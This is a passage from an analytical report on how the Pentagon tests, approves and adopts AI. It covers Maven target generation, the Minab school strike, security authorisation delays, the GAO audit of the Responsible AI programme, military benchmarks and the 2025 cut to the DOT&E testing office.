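Supply rules could cause further retesting. Starting with the second phase, the Pentagon expected to refuse drones with motors or batteries from countries such as China. Steckler notes that Ukrainian manufacturers still need some Chinese parts. If a winning drone has to change its motor or battery, the new version may handle differently or have less range, so the old score will be only partial evidence of how it performs.

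### Faster approvals for weapons against drones

The Pentagon is also trying to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or jam drones, after a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 and a corrected version on 5 November. Between them, they affect at least four kinds of approval:

- **Authority to operate.** Officials must set up a single process for the whole department, cutting the wait for this security approval from months to days or weeks. The faster process is for systems that have already passed testing.
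- **Weapon safety reviews.** A counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for reviewers to use.
- **Radio spectrum.** The Pentagon's chief information officer had 30 days to review how its components request frequencies and recommend ways to speed up approval.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers must still review the weapons. The corrected memo sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

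Vincent's two reports, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026) and the later one on the corrected copy, do not describe the memos abolishing any approval. The November version drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel. But according to a footnote, the correction removes references to that post, so the deletion does not show that the review itself has ended.

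The plan for authority to operate is the clearest case of the Pentagon using test results to save time. A company with good evidence would get through security approval in weeks, which gives it a reason to test early. Sharing hazard assessments could keep offices from repeating each other's work. Spectrum approval may be harder to speed up because some of the authorities that grant it are outside the Pentagon. They have reason to be careful, since a jammer near an American city can interfere with civilian radios.

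The memos also put pressure on the people who give approvals. The September version tells them to treat delay as an operational risk, and under the corrected version officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. The record will therefore include reviewers who refuse an unsafe weapon but may omit those who approve it, at least until something goes wrong. That could encourage reviewers to approve weapons they have doubts about.

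But the same records could provide evidence that is missing for most of the Pentagon's programmes. If officials record when each request arrived, what held it up and whether the reviewer found a real fault, auditors could separate useful checks from time spent in a queue. If they record only delays and denials, even a refusal that caught a real fault would look like an obstacle.

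## Maven, targeting software that spread quickly

US forces had only dozens of LUCAS drones when the war with Iran began, but they used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to find and choose targets throughout the air campaign. Because Maven is not a weapon, it avoids several of the approvals that an armed drone needs. It still needs a security approval called an authority to operate, which may delay such tools more than tests of the AI do.

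### From an image to a proposed target

Maven gathers satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other data. Computer-vision models mark objects in the images that look like missile launchers, for example, and the software combines the data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and suggests munitions and a direction of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

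Maven now also includes language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. People then decide whether to strike. US targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves the strike.

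### Why Maven is not an autonomous weapon

Maven proposes targets but leaves the decision to attack to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. After a commander approves a target, a crew might launch a cruise missile at its coordinates. The missile does not choose what to hit, so it is not autonomous either. If the Army connected Maven to a launcher that fired at every proposed target without human approval, the combination would meet the definition, even though the software and missiles would be the same.

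| Check | Armed drone that picks its own targets | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Yes, unless exempt | No |
| Legal review as a weapon | Yes | Presumably not |
| Airworthiness certification | Yes | No |
| Tests required by Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No, but general software policy requires testing |
| Authority to operate | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review of each proposed strike | Usually impossible, because the drone picks the target after launch | Yes, under targeting doctrine |

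For Maven, much of the burden therefore falls on the people who check each target. But Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by whether a person makes the decision, however carefully they make it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation found that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, though the Israeli military disputes parts of the account. US intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If each decision took 10 minutes, the military would need 167 reviewers working at once. At 20 seconds each, it would need six, and Maven would fall outside the directive in either case.

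### From under 100 targets a day to 5,000

Maven has been in development since 2017, at first mainly to find objects in images. By 2024 US forces were using it to locate enemy positions in the Red Sea and elsewhere, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets during the 38-day air campaign against Iran. Breaking Defense reported that military users consumed 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

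Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven a program of record, generally a lasting program with its own funding, and required every service to adopt it by September 2026. It is unclear whether they all met the deadline.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, supplied the best-known figures for Maven's speed. As Steckler reports them, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it had computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Claude simplified operators' work. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 5,000 figure to Project Maven, so it comes from people with an interest in the program's success.

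The figures do not show how many of the targets were correct, or whether "processing" a target means that the software marked an object, an analyst checked it, or a commander approved a strike. They are also weak evidence of military results. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran come to about 340 a day, and at 5,000 a day staff could have processed all of them in less than three days. Something else must have limited the pace of the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions, approvals or a lack of worthwhile targets. Steckler argues that the bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic or operational outcomes, and compares the target count with the count of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

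### What the accuracy tests measured

The only published accuracy results are from 2024 or earlier. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports, using Pentagon data published by Bloomberg, that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These accounts do not give the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

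The tests predate Maven's use in Iran, and the models may have improved a lot since. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether they have. A language model added to Maven does a different job from the object detectors. It might rank targets badly even if every object in the images were labeled correctly, or invent a detail that no image supports.

A single accuracy figure also cannot show how many proposed targets are wrong. Suppose an area holds 1,000 trucks, 20 of which carry rocket launchers. A detector that flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the ordinary trucks classifies nearly 98 percent of the trucks correctly. But it flags 18 launchers and about 20 ordinary trucks, so more than half of the targets it proposes are wrong.

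The accuracy of Maven and its reviewers together matters more than that of either alone. If Maven misidentifies 40 objects in 100 and reviewers correct three-quarters of the mistakes, 10 remain, fewer than the 16 that analysts made by themselves. If reviewers trust the software and correct only a quarter, 30 remain. Both cases assume that reviewers never overrule a correct answer. Kane and Chaudhry propose testing how closely operators check Maven at wartime speed, which would help show which case is more realistic.

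Maven's use grew even though its published results were worse than those of human analysts, which is a problem for the argument that troops avoid tools with weak evidence behind them. The military may have better results that it keeps secret, and some staff had years to learn when to trust the software. Orders and the pressure of war could also have made people use a tool they doubted.

### The strike on a school in Minab

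On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Kane and Chaudhry put the deaths at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182.

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026) said a preliminary US assessment had then found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, Egypt Independent reports, but the Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had not released them or directly accepted blame. In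 September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

Outdated intelligence appears to have been a central cause. The military believed the site was an Iranian naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not share information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

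The public evidence does not settle what part AI played. Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate targets that day, but this does not show that either one proposed, ranked or checked the school. In March, before investigators had finished, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the evidence so far pointed to wider failures in US targeting rather than a discrete AI error. Neither account rules out that software contributed by passing on the old record or leaving people less time to question it.

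Faster targeting can make bad records more dangerous even if the AI makes no mistakes. Suppose 1 record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. Staff who process 100 targets a day will see one such record about every ten days. At 5,000 targets a day, they will see about five daily, and they will miss more of them unless they also have more time for checking.

A test of image recognition would not find this fault, because a model could label every building correctly while a separate database still listed the school as a naval base. Testers would have to run the whole process, from old records to a commander's approval, and plant some outdated entries to see whether anyone noticed. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could catch old records, but the checking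 software would also need testing.

### How software gets authority to operate

Authority to operate addresses a different risk, that software would let an attacker into a network. This risk is serious for targeting software because an intruder who changed a set of coordinates could redirect a strike. The authorization does not establish whether the software can tell a school from a naval base.

Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, follows an imaginary programme through the process, which the Pentagon calls the Risk Management Framework.

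| Step | What happens | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The programme finds an authorising official and learns what that official requires | There is no central directory, and some forms are on restricted websites |
| Categorise | The programme decides how sensitive its data are | Officials interpret the same guidance differently |
| Select controls | The programme chooses security requirements, often several hundred, from a catalogue of more than 1,000 | Officials rarely make clear which ones matter most |
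| Implement | Contractors install safeguards and upload evidence | Staff copy much of the evidence by hand |
| Assess | Assessors check the documents and the system | Few assessors understand AI |
| Authorise | The official accepts or rejects the remaining risk | Queues are long, and officials return incomplete packages |
| Monitor | The programme tracks changes and new threats | It is unclear which updates need another review |

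Software that holds the most sensitive intelligence also needs approval from the intelligence agencies. Maven probably needed both, because it works with satellite images and electronic communications.

Nobody has reliable figures for how long all this takes. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no baseline. The Navy officer's estimate of three to six months or longer is at the low end. Kane and Chaudhry say a single approval can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait of less than six months. A cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 federal projects found waits of up to 36 months. The estimates differ partly because programme managers count from the contract, while authorising officials count from the day they receive a complete package.

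Carroll traces many of the delays to incentives. An authorising official may take the blame for a security breach but faces no penalty for a late system, so asking for another document is always the safer choice. Programmes respond by looking for officials who demand less, so a strict process can end up with lenient reviewers. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that software was "the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", and that fixes for known problems had been waiting for approval. The officer is unnamed and the account does not identify the software or the deaths, so it shows how harmful a delay could be but not how often delays cause such harm.

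### Attempts to shorten the approval

Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014. It was meant to replace occasional reviews of each system's security with constant checks, but programmes still rarely achieve it. In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called the existing approvals "archaic" and said she was "blowing up" the process. Congress has also written continuous authorisation into law, along with reciprocity, under which one part of the military accepts another's security review.

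The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, turns some of these aims into rules:

- Software teams must produce security evidence in a form that computers can read, and authorising officials must accept it instead of repeating the same assessment.
- Teams must treat testing and security scans as continuous work, not as a final gate.
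- Operational testers must accept automated test results and data from real use, provided they are realistic enough.
- Programmes must still plan periodic, independent government tests of their cyber defences.

The first rule could save months when a service wants software that another already uses. It will help less with a first approval. Carroll concludes that newcomers lose a disproportionate share of their time in the early steps, finding an official and learning what that official wants, before there is any evidence to share. The instruction also leaves the intelligence agencies' authority unchanged, so software like Maven could get through the Pentagon's process faster and still have to wait for those agencies' approval.

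In October the Army announced Project Gatekeeper, which will use AI to vet companies' code in an isolated environment (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). This could relieve the shortage of assessors, but an AI reviewer that missed one kind of flaw could miss it in every product. Neither reform has been running long enough for anyone to measure how much time it saves.

### Whether security approval or AI testing causes more delay

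Security approval has probably delayed military software more than AI-specific testing has. Several sources report waits of months or years for approval, while GAO reported no testing delay for Maven or the other three Pentagon systems in its survey of federal AI purchases. Much of that time goes to queues and paperwork. In Carroll's example, assessors have one or two weeks to review the system, but the finished package then waits for months.

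But this compares a mandatory check with AI testing, which the Pentagon has often been unable to carry out. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks to judge language models. If it required a proper comparison with human analysts for every new version, AI testing might take longer than the mandatory check.

There is no public record of how long Maven waited for approval. Palantir runs Foundry, one of several platforms the government has already approved. Carroll writes that such platforms can automatically meet more than 80 percent of the security requirements for applications designed to run on them. If Maven benefited from this, its quick spread is little guide to what a small company with no approved platform would face. In March 2025, Hegseth ordered the use of the Software Acquisition Pathway, which Albon (2025), in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition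 approach in new memo*, describes as a way to field software-heavy systems faster. The order does not remove the small company's disadvantage. Programs on the pathway are expected to deliver a product within a year, and a newcomer could spend much of that year looking for an authorising official.

Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to give fast-changing models provisional security approval by default, but only if a separate test of what each model can do remains compulsory. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Whatever one thinks of its politics, they are right to separate security from capability, because a faster security review does not make a model better at finding targets. The September instruction partly meets their condition. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), each part of the department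 must verify before deployment that an AI tool performs well enough on benchmarks. But each part also works out the risks and safeguards for its own uses, so the people who want a targeting tool may have a large say in how accurate it has to be.

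## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a common set of expectations for AI, which apply to software such as Maven as well as to weapons. It promotes them through its Responsible AI programme, where it makes the most ambitious case for assurance, that good evidence will get AI into use sooner. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for the programme, quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), says that Responsible AI "fosters trust and accuracy to overcome uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speeds adoption.

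### From principles to a plan

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People should remain answerable for what the AI does, and developers should try to limit unintended bias. Specialists should be able to audit its data and methods. Each system should have defined uses and pass tests for them, and people should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

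Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set out six tenets for applying them. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, how the Pentagon develops and buys AI, the requirements for each system, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Under the tenet on trust, the Pentagon is supposed to earn troops' confidence through testing, monitoring and training.

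The 2022 plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, divided this work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance and supplies tools. The services and agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, carry out most of the work. CDAO officials told GAO that appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component was one of the first lines of effort to be finished.

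The plan's reasoning holds only if the tests are good and the people who will use a system, such as a ship's captain, see the results, believe them, and act differently because of them.

### What GAO found in October 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the programme. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO interviewed officials, examined CDAO's records and surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

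EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results of the survey, which ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025.

| Answer about the component or its project | Components (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Would monitor the AI's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 |
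| Did not know whether anyone would monitor them | 3 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| Said no requirement for the project matched the tenets | 4 |

The components had made more progress on committees than on the projects themselves. The last row is a bad sign for the programme because contractors build and test what the requirements specify. If the requirements include nothing resembling the tenets, the project may never produce the evidence that is supposed to win users' trust. Some of these projects may still have had strict requirements under other names, such as those in Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons. A respondent who did not know about monitoring may also have been the wrong person to ask.

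GAO warns that the survey cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher, so the ten projects were less than 3 percent of the total. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with about 12 to 74 percent of all projects, at 95 percent confidence. But the survey does show that some Pentagon AI projects lacked requirements based on the tenets four years after Hicks issued them.

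By April 2026, CDAO's documents listed 29 of the Responsible AI plan's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, which leaves 35 finished, or 55 percent. The Pentagon had aimed to finish 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It was therefore about 14 lines behind the first target several months after the deadline. CDAO counted each finished line equally, whether it involved appointing an official or building a test tool, and had no measure of whether the work made AI more trustworthy.

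A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That is one person for every 126 reported uses of AI, though the Pentagon's components are supposed to do most of the work themselves. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven posts while the Pentagon reorganised the office.

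The council where components share advice on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that covered most of GAO's survey. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during those months they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own oversight. The council is meeting again but has no charter, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

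Some obstacles were more practical. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the most sensitive military projects run. An Air Force respondent said companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. More staff at CDAO might fix the Marine Corps' problem, but fixing the Air Force's would require better contracts.

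The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage, but GAO lists both recommendations as open. The Pentagon's response to an earlier recommendation suggests that this could take a long time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the Pentagon define who does what when its components work together on AI. The Pentagon agreed and issued a charter for CDAO in November 2024, but had to revise it after moving the office under a different official in August 2025. It now expects to finish in April 2027, five years after the recommendation.

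The programme is therefore a poor test of its own claim. The Pentagon reported hundreds of uses of AI while much of the assurance plan was unfinished, so adoption did not require the full plan, but it might have been faster or wider with it. The accounts of the audit also contain no example of a project delayed by Responsible AI requirements, as one would expect if some projects had none.

### How the January 2026 strategy redefined the programme

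Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 gave the term "Responsible AI" a different meaning. A passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" says the Department of War must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and must use models free of company policies that could limit lawful military uses. The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the five principles, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its directives.

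The older programme was about whether a system works and whether people can check and stop it. The new passage is mainly about what a model's maker has trained it to say or forbidden the military to do with it. A model could meet both new conditions and still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher. However, requiring truthful answers is a kind of assurance, and a good benchmark for truthfulness could catch models that invent facts.

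Most of the strategy is about speed, and it set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Each service chief and combatant commander names an AI integration lead |
| 8 February 2026 | Each military department, combatant command and defence agency picks at least three AI projects to accelerate |
| 9 April 2026 | CDAO sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 8 July 2026 | Standard language allowing "any lawful use" goes into contracts for AI services |
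| 9 July 2026 | Seven "pace-setting projects" hold their first demonstrations with users |
| Within 30 days of each public release | Vendors' newest models are ready for military use |

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is in charge of the Barrier Removal Board and its power to waive requirements. The Under Secretary also supervises CDAO and oversees the developmental testing of autonomous weapons. Having one person in charge could settle disputes quickly, but it also means that the official responsible for removing delays oversees much of the testing that might cause them. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

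*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on procurement law, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". It also points out that contracting officers have no method for judging a model's objectivity, though they are required to, and that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing their numbers. The commentary is right that someone has to understand a requirement to waive it sensibly. A tester without the experience to tell which trials duplicate earlier work may have to waive everything or nothing.

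The strategy aims to improve AI by giving troops new tools early, having them report problems within days, and having developers send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, trust comes from using a system rather than from reading about its tests. Many people come to trust ordinary software this way, and it works well when users can see the mistakes. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a familiar document will soon notice if it leaves things out. But an analyst may never learn that a building on a target list was a clinic, so months of use could build confidence in the system without revealing the fault.

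CDAO also has to measure how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy AI, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Which systems keep their funding will depend largely on these figures. The strategy does not require a similar count of errors. Measures of mission impact might capture some errors, but a widely used tool that is often wrong could still look successful.

### Does test evidence lead people to use AI?

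The story of the warship captain who put off an AI-based update during the fighting with the Houthis shows that hesitation delayed the use of software that was ready. But Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training rather than a lack of tests. Unlike a test report, doctrine would have set out when the crew should rely on the software and who was responsible if it failed, and training would have let them practise with it.

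Another, simpler explanation is that a captain under missile attack has good reason to refuse any change to a working combat system, whether or not AI is involved. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what test results the captain had seen, whether other captains who saw the same results installed the update, and whether this captain installed it once the ship was out of danger.

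The Navy may soon have better evidence of whether testing affects captains' decisions to install updates. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense says the Navy has begun sending updates over the air to ships' radar, sonar and weapons. Such updates once had to wait for a maintenance period and a formal test event. Captains could now have to decide far more often whether to install or postpone an update, possibly with less testing behind each one. If test evidence matters to them, they should postpone thinly tested updates more often than well-tested ones, and the Navy could check this in its installation records.

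Laboratory research partly supports the trust argument. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had university students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was more reliable than they were. Telling them why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, which is roughly what the Pentagon hopes test evidence will do. But the explanation had this effect even when the aid did not deserve their trust. The students also had far less at stake than a crew in combat.

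Good evidence should sometimes make people use a system less, because more trust is not always better. Suppose half of all missions take place in smoke, and an aid identifies vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time in clear air but 50 percent in smoke, while a crew without it is right 75 percent of the time in both.

| How the crew uses the aid | Share of missions using it | Correct identifications |
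|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |
| Only in clear air | 50% | 82.5% |

A crew that always trusts the aid does worse than one that ignores it. Tests that reveal the aid's weakness in smoke would halve its use compared with always trusting it, and raise accuracy by 12.5 points. Judging the programme by usage alone would wrongly count this as a failure.

People have already died because operators trusted automated systems too much. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The reported 20-second checks of people flagged by Israel's Lavender system may be a more recent example of over-trust, but haste or orders could explain them equally well.

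Convenience can also lead people to adopt a tool without much evidence that it works. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, asked a short-staffed team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. Fortune (2026) reports that the team returned about a week later and called the result "the best report we’ve written in the past five years". Nobody seems to have needed test results before trying it. A poor draft does little harm because the team can read and correct it. The trust argument is probably stronger for weapons and targeting software, where users cannot check the output so easily and a mistake can kill. But Maven's use grew even though its published accuracy figures were below those of human analysts, so the argument does not always hold there either.

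The usage data the January strategy calls for would allow a fairer test. CDAO could give a new tool to 40 similar units, choose 20 at random to receive a clear account of its test results, and compare how often each group used the tool and caught its mistakes. If the informed units used the tool sooner in conditions where it worked and less where it didn't, that would be good evidence for the claim the Pentagon made in 2022.

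### The shortage of military evaluations

Such an experiment needs test results relevant to the unit's work, and few exist for language models. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, counted studies of language-model benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. The number of studies rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks and biosecurity.

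The count comes from a simple search of one public repository, so it misses classified evaluations and those that companies keep private. Still, an officer who wants to know whether a model can draft a sound plan for moving a brigade will not learn much from its score on school examinations. Jensen and Atalan note that popular benchmarks use fixed questions with clean data and clear answers, whereas in war an enemy tries to deceive the person asking. CDAO has published guidelines for testing AI but, according to Jensen and Atalan, lacks a working collection of military benchmarks to go with them. The Pentagon's September instruction on software requires checks against benchmarks before an AI tool is deployed, but it will not achieve much until suitable ones exist.

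Jensen and Atalan propose a Defense Benchmarking Suite, which universities, companies, nonprofits and government would build together. They want evaluators to treat a model less like a software product and more like a junior staff officer. Evaluators would judge whether it understands a commander's intent and handles ambiguity. They also call for realistic test environments, common standards and "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI.

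An uplift study tests whether people do better with the software than without it, which is what the military most needs to know. It need not take long. To detect an improvement from 75 to 82.5 percent, as in the vehicle example, evaluators would need roughly 460 decisions with the aid and 460 without it (for an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level). Ten officers who each made 20 decisions a day could finish in a week. In practice the study would need a larger sample, because one officer's decisions resemble each other, but it could still meet a 30-day deadline for new models if the scenarios and scoring already existed. Finding rare, catastrophic errors would take far longer.

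It is harder to score a model on military plans than on identifying objects in photographs. Whether a photograph shows a launcher is a matter of fact, but experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan is good, and a war that would settle the matter may never happen. If three judges give the same plan very different marks, the model's average score is weak evidence of how good the model is.

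An open collection of benchmarks has risks. Companies could train their models on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and raise their scores without making the models perform any better in the field. An enemy could study the tasks to learn which deceptions the models fail to notice. The Pentagon could publish sample tasks and keep the real ones secret, but then it would need cleared staff to write, run and replace the secret tasks as models improve, and the division in charge of Responsible AI had three people in February.

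## The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's testing office

DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, lost most of its staff because Hegseth abolished their posts, unlike the Responsible AI Division, which had posts it could not fill. He said in May 2025 that the cut would get weapons to troops faster. If independent testing slows fielding, programmes should have sped up afterwards, so the cut is a rough test of that view.

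### Why Congress wanted a second opinion

The armed services run most operational tests and write the first evaluations. DOT&E approves the test plans, observes tests and draws its own conclusions from the data. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says these conclusions cover both the weapon and the unit that uses it.

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after a 91 to 5 vote in the Senate. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) attributes that vote to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. A military service that has spent years asking for money for a weapon is reluctant to report that the weapon doesn't work, and its testers answer to its leaders. Congress therefore had the testing office's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

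DOT&E can refuse a test plan, but it often has to rely on publicity to get a weapon fixed. In 2000 it found the V-22 Osprey aircraft not operationally suitable, and the Pentagon kept flying it, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in *Warren to Hegseth* (2025). Warren's office adds that the aircraft eventually killed 64 service members, but does not show how many of them died because of the faults DOT&E had reported.

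### What the memorandum ordered

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) on 27 May. It says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The office could keep 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It had to send staff on loan back to the services and lose all its support contractors within seven days, though it could ask for some contractors back after 60 days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

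The Pentagon also said the change would remove duplication and show the services greater trust. This argument has some merit. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the office added value but was "burdensome", and that scaling back its expanded scope might make sense. A former senior official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services have their own robust testing organisations. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards.

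William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, doubted that the services' testers could manage alone. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's test centre might lack the "clout" to get a fault fixed. The Pentagon has never published the internal review, so outsiders cannot check which functions it found redundant or how much time they took.

Reports put the staff cut at anything from half to about 80 percent because they count different people.

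| Who or what is counted | Before | Ordered level | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Staff plus 100 to 200 contractors | 194 to 294 | 46 | 76% to 84% |
| Annual budget | about $389 million | under $89 million | at least 77% |

The first row goes from the 82 civilians and 12 military staff in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) to the memorandum's 45 posts plus one senior executive, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine counts separately. The figures for civilian posts come from GAO, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It is unclear why GAO found more civilians than Military Times. Warren's 74 percent matches none of the rows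 but falls between the percentages for the two counts of civilian posts. Her "almost 80 percent" for the budget fits the promised saving.

Most of that saving cannot have come from civil servants' pay, because even at $250,000 each, the 96 abolished posts would have cost only $24 million a year. Much of the rest had gone to outside experts, mainly at the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, two nonprofit research organisations.

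The office has since recovered a little. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, shows 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, still 64 percent below the original 126.

### Did programmes speed up?

Fielding dates show no general improvement. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. GAO's July 2026 assessment put the average at just over 12 years. But a year is little time to change a 12-year schedule, and most of these programmes had made their plans long before the cut.

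Some newer programmes did move quickly. The LUCAS drone went into combat nine months after the memorandum, and the Air Force awarded production contracts for its uncrewed combat jets four months early. But the Pentagon had begun work on both in 2024, and no official appears to have credited the cut to the testing office with speeding them up.

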